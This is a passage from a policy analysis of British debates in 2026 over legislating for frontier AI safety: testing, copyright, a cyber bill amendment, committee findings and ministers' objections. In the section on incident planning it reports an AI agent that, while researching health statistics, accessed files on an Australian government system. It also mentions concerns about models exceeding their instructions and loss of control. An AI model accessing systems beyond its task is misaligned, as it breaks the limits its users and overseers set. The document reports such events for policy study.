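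Narayan spoke more directly about frontier risks at Labour's conference in Liverpool at the end of September. Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, had warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune asked Narayan about this warning, and he said that when people in the labs are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". He continued, "The risks have only grown, so testing is good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*).

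In July Narayan argued that good testing before release mattered more than legislation. By late September he was calling testing insufficient, as many supporters of a bill had, but he proposed different remedies. He wanted countries to strengthen their defences and Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to help shape international principles for AI. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Burnham told the conference the presidency would lead to a "new global code".

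An international agreement could reach American developers that British law might not. But it would depend on the American government, and the White House had reportedly warned G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Britain could also negotiate a code abroad while legislating at home, and Narayan did not explain why a domestic testing law would interfere with the negotiations.

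He told Fortune that he was most concerned about the steady rise in cyber security risk that people and organisations already faced. He also worried that AI tools would make biological and chemical attacks easier, and that models would go beyond what people had asked them to do. He was more doubtful about human extinction, saying that the "logical loops" needed to turn these problems into an existential question were "quite significant and severe". By 2 December he was suggesting that he was worried about extinction too, as Lynch (2026) reported in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*.

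A few days after the conference opened, Narayan complained that Westminster had too much "doomerism" about AI, a common label for the expectation that it will end in catastrophe. He said the government had to find a middle ground between that and "boomerism", its optimistic counterpart, according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). This fits what he told Fortune, where he took the warnings seriously without accepting the worst of them. But the case for compulsory testing does not depend on expecting catastrophe. AISI already tested for dangers that included cyberattacks and biological weapons, both high on Narayan's own list.

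### The copyright argument

Narayan was bluntest about legislation at the Politico Pub, an event at the conference, where he said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Responding to the calls for a law on superintelligence, he argued that Britain had in effect already banned it. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that under existing copyright law it was "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model based on the transformer architecture", Breese reported. The transformer is the neural network design behind most of today's leading language models.

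The claim has some basis. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, which they normally have to copy to collect and process. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a protected work in Britain needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. The Act has an exception for computer analysis of text and data, but only for non-commercial research, so a company building a commercial model cannot rely on it. Much of the writing on the open internet is in copyright, and it has millions of owners.

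But the law restricts the copying, and a developer can lawfully train a model of any design on material that it owns or has licensed, or whose copyright has expired. John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". In his view the minister was really describing how difficult and expensive it would be to obtain rights to datasets as large as transformers need. That commercial obstacle may be enough to deter a company from training a frontier model in Britain, but a sufficiently rich developer could pay to remove it.

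The word "illegal" is also misleading because training on unlicensed material, though it may infringe copyright, is unlikely to be a criminal offence. Enforcement generally falls to the owners of the works, who can sue in the civil courts for compensation or an order to stop, or may prefer to sell the developer a licence. None of this protects the public from a dangerous model, since a developer that had licensed all its training data would have complied with copyright law even if its model could help somebody build a biological weapon.

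The larger difficulty is that British copyright law applies to copying in Britain, and the leading American developers can train their models elsewhere. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the picture agency Getty alleged that Stability AI had copied its images to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing described the case as the closest British courts had come to testing copyright law on AI development. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain and abandoned that part of its claim, so the court did not have to decide whether training the model in Britain would have been lawful.

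Narayan had made the geographical point himself in July, when he argued that a British testing law would be hard to enforce. The same point makes copyright a poor substitute for such a law. If the companies do not train their models in Britain, restricting training there does not stop people in Britain from using the resulting models, or an agent running abroad from attacking a British computer.

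His point about infrastructure was sounder in the short term, since training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power. But the government was trying to build more of it in Britain, and Narayan was promoting AI growth zones and calling for "a sovereign level of data centre capacity". If those plans succeeded, Britain would become a more practical place to train large models. Narayan did not say whether he would want a bill then.

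Together, the two arguments have some force against the domestic part of Sobel's bill, because a ban on building superintelligence in Britain would have little immediate effect if no company could build it there. They do not apply to Kyle's proposal, because AISI can test a model before release wherever the developer trained it.

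## Targeted measures and renewed calls for a bill, October to December 2026

On 12 October 2026 Narayan set out plans on AI safety in a speech at Imperial College London and a written statement to Parliament. Four days earlier Breese had reported that the government was struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should address. Narayan told his audience, "We will use every power at our disposal. We will legislate wherever necessary."

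This is compatible with his remark at the party conference that he would not do a bill for its own sake, though it sounds firmer. Both times he made a bill depend on need, without saying what would show that need. He immediately added that the government would not "look to law alone" and would also rely on British science and institutions.

Narayan had first described how Parliament passed laws early in the industrial revolution to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. That changed in 1833 with the creation of a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors. He concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as new laws.

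The example helps supporters of a bill at least as much as it helps Narayan. In his account, laws failed for lack of inspectors, but Parliament created those inspectors by statute, in the Factory Act 1833, and gave them the right to enter a mill whether or not its owner agreed. In 2026 Britain already had inspectors in AISI's more than 100 technical specialists, but no law gave them the right to see a model.

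### Whom the October measures bind

In the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. But most of what he announced placed no obligations on anyone outside government.

He began with AISI's access to models before release, which remained voluntary. Over the previous few weeks, ministers had worked with the companies and the American government to "retain" it, in talks that ran from the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. AISI was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it evidently still had access. But if keeping that access takes weeks of diplomacy, it is not very secure. It also now seems to depend on the American government as well as the companies.

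Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Carrillo, 2026, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*). The government had no general power to stop a developer who ignored this advice.

The most concrete measure applied only to the government's own computers. In two pilot programmes, officials had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories, where programs' source code is stored, across 18 departments. That averages about two and a half per repository, but the total is not broken down by severity. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work, giving priority to the systems at highest risk. The work is useful, and it also gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply the models.

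Planning for incidents caused by AI agents was at an earlier stage. Narayan had announced money for this in September, and in October he said the government was taking "the first steps" towards a plan, with the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and AISI. Officials would need to establish quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. Carrillo mentions a case of the kind they had in mind, in which an OpenAI agent researching health statistics accessed files on an Australian government system in June. In such a case the developer is likely to hold much of the evidence, including records of what the agent did and why, but the statement would not oblige the developer to share it.

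Narayan promised only to "explore" how Britain's hardware expertise could help outsiders check companies' claims about the way they build and run their AI systems. In principle, a chip could record the work it has done, so that an inspector could confirm how a company had used its computers without trusting the company or seeing its secrets. Such tools could one day make a law or treaty much easier to enforce, but they would not oblige companies to submit to checks.

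The wider programme was the responsibility of an AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, the former science minister. The taskforce reports directly to the prime minister and also places no binding requirements on companies. It makes it harder to tell who is responsible for AI policy, because Narayan already worked for two departments and Burnham now had a third source of advice. A proposal for a bill could come from either department or from the taskforce.

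### The cyber bill and the reported duty on developers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, by then before the House of Lords, was the only measure in the statement with legal force behind it. It would impose duties on operators of essential services. Narayan said ministers were considering how to strengthen it against AI-enabled cyber attacks and loss of control over AI systems. One idea was to identify and report near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Airlines share such reports so that others can correct a fault before it causes a crash. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, described the legislative part of the package as "tweaks".

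Narayan promised to discuss the proposals with "the operators who would need to deliver them", so he seems to have been thinking mainly of hospitals and energy companies. They can report an AI agent behaving strangely on their own networks, but not what happens inside a developer's laboratory. Narayan had told Parliament in September that all of the summer's incidents took place in testing or development environments.

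The same day, *Британия ужесточит контроль над технологиями искусственного интеллекта* ("Britain will tighten control over artificial intelligence technologies", 2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, said the British authorities were preparing to introduce safety reporting for AI models. Narayan announced no such duty. Either ministers had a broader measure in draft than he was ready to reveal, or the report overstated the near-miss proposal.

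The government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill a week later, on 19 October. Its purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, was to learn how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from happening again. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Ministers make secondary legislation under powers in an existing Act, and Parliament can usually accept or reject it but not amend it.

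Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described what appears to be the same amendment much more dramatically. In her reading, the new clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world and give it very broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms.

Both accounts could be right, because a clause can grant wide powers for a modest stated purpose and let ministers decide later how much of those powers to use. If Smith's reading is right, the government was seeking something close to compulsory testing through a cyber security bill, while still declining to introduce a frontier AI bill. This route has drawbacks for anyone who wants firm rules. Developers would not have to do anything until ministers used the power, and Parliament would have less control over the detail than it would with a frontier AI bill. A cyber security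 law may also be poorly suited to other dangers that AISI already tests for, such as AI help with biological weapons.

The UK still had no general duty to report incidents on 18 November, when MPs listed its absence among the gaps in British law.

### The committee's ten gaps

Those MPs sat on Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which opened an inquiry into AI safety the day after Narayan's speech. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said that Britain could not allow AI companies "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". The committee also planned to judge the new protections proposed for the cyber bill against the evidence it heard.

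Narayan (2026) had written to Byrne in September that he looked forward to meeting him in October, but Narayan was not a witness at the opening hearing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists researchers on the first panel, including former employees of the AI companies. Policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed, including Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords. The government sent AISI's director, Henry De Zoete, and two senior civil servants, who could explain its policy, but only a minister can say whether the government wants a bill. Narayan's fullest evidence to Byrne on that question was still from 8 July, in an earlier inquiry.

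The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report five weeks later. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to Labour, so the report is hard to dismiss as the opposition's work. The committee found ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. It has no statutory power to obtain a model for testing and lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. No one independently verifies companies' safety claims. Developers do not have to report incidents or prove that a model is safe before releasing it, and they face too few controls on how they train, contain and use models internally.

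The last three gaps are insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases, inadequate means for people harmed by AI to hold anyone liable and obtain redress, and insufficient protection for whistleblowers. A release is irreversible when, for example, a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download.

Kyle's 2024 plan would have dealt with the second gap, access to models, but left most of the others open. The committee wants to go considerably further and describes five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would be the largest change for developers, because it would make them responsible for working out what safety requires,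 much as health and safety law does for employers. Kyle wanted to hold them to particular testing agreements.

The committee does not think one bill could do all this, and it asks the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. The request is fair because the government had already put AI provisions into laws on data, crime and online safety, and was now adding them to one on cyber security.

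The committee also tries to answer the government on growth. Using OECD estimates, it says AI could add up to £38 billion a year to national output, but that people will not adopt technology they do not trust. The figure measures what AI might contribute if adoption goes well, not how much of that Britain is losing through distrust or how much a frontier AI law would recover. Many people who distrust AI at work may be worried about their jobs, which none of the ten gaps covers.

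By convention the government replies to a select committee within two months, which gave ministers until mid-January 2027. Burnham and Reynolds addressed parts of the argument before then.

### Burnham's four principles

On 30 November Byrne questioned the prime minister at a committee hearing and published the exchange in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne said the urgent issue was that some companies had begun using AI to improve AI without people in the loop. Burnham read from a letter he had just received, in which AISI warned that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" but stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

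He then set out four principles. People must stay in control of AI at every level and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about what they know and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies. The fourth was to use AI for good, which for Burnham included keeping models in the hands of good actors.

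Byrne said Burnham's principles echoed his committee's report, and the second and third correspond closely to the gaps on incident reporting and verification. But the committee proposed changes to British law, while the principles placed no obligation on any company. Burnham offered them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20.

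Burnham also described what he had heard in private from the leading companies, including Anthropic. He said some people in the industry had told him that "intervention is needed" because even they were worried about the pace. They may not have wanted a British testing law, but their concern makes it less plausible that every developer would treat one as a reason to leave the UK.

### Reynolds and the argument about access

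Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a testing law more plainly than Narayan ever had. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). That is true, but it is true of every safety law, and the committee had itself written that no single approach was enough.

*UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Reynolds opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, mainly because Britain might then have "lost access to the frontier models". He also said that no country could pass such a law on its own. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had just called for testing before release to become the norm, which Reynolds could support while still opposing a law.

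"Access" here can mean either that people, businesses and public services in Britain can use the newest models at all, or that AISI can examine a model before anybody else can use it. According to the Guardian, whose report Constantin cites, officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created.

To cut off ordinary users, a company would have to give up its British customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still sell their models in the European Union, although its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The EU is an imperfect comparison, because it is a much larger market and does not require developers to submit every such model to a public body before release. A company might well accept a British law but launch its models in Britain later than elsewhere. Even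 a short delay could matter for cyber security, since attackers abroad would not have to wait. Constantin notes AISI's finding that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. British defenders would want tools that good as soon as their opponents had them.

The fear about AISI is more realistic, because a company can end early access without losing any sales. AISI would then get the model on the day of release, along with everybody else. But how far this counts against a law depends on what the law requires. Setting up a regulator without requiring early access might annoy the companies and gain nothing in return. If Parliament made testing before release a condition of selling a model in Britain, a company that refused the test would lose its British customers.

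This is close to Byrne's reply to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries routinely do this with imported goods. A foreign carmaker has to meet British safety standards to sell its cars in Britain, even if it has no factory there. The same approach answers much of Narayan's July objection about enforcing a British law against foreign companies, because the legal duty would apply to the sale.

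Enforcement is difficult because the final sanction against a company that refuses to comply is to keep its model off the British market, which is the loss Reynolds wants to avoid. The threat works only if the company expects Britain to carry it out and would rather submit to a test than lose the sales. Nobody has tried this with a frontier developer in Britain, so both men are guessing about how the companies would respond. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds pointed to the concentration of development in the United States and China. That concentration limits Britain's bargaining power, but choosing not to legislate would give Britain no control over the models.

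Terms of sale would also not cover some of the dangers that worry Byrne most. A developer can use a powerful model internally to build the next one without ever offering it to a British customer, which Byrne asked about in his first question to Burnham. Anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad without buying it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most of the leading models come from companies outside the UK's jurisdiction and open-weight models are difficult to control after release. A British law could make a real difference to the closed models that most businesses pay for, but much less difference in these other cases.

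The amendment to the cyber bill complicates Reynolds's position. If it does what Smith says, Reynolds's own government asked Parliament for powers to inspect and test foreign AI companies seven weeks before he warned that a legal duty could drive them away. Ministers could reply that a reserve power is less provocative than a duty that applies to every release. But they would then have accepted that some legal power over foreign developers is worth the risk, and would be arguing about how to design the law.

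In July, Narayan had applied the access argument only to AISI's early access, and he had left a statutory footing open. Reynolds extended the argument to the public's use of the newest models and gave a firmer answer. He is also more senior than Narayan, so his refusal is probably a better guide to the prospects for a testing law than Narayan's promise to legislate "wherever necessary".

Reynolds's objection to acting alone fits Burnham's hope for a common set of rules through the G20. If several large countries required the same tests, a company would gain little by avoiding Britain. But an international agreement would not change British law by itself. To make one binding on AI companies, Burnham would still have to bring a bill to Parliament.
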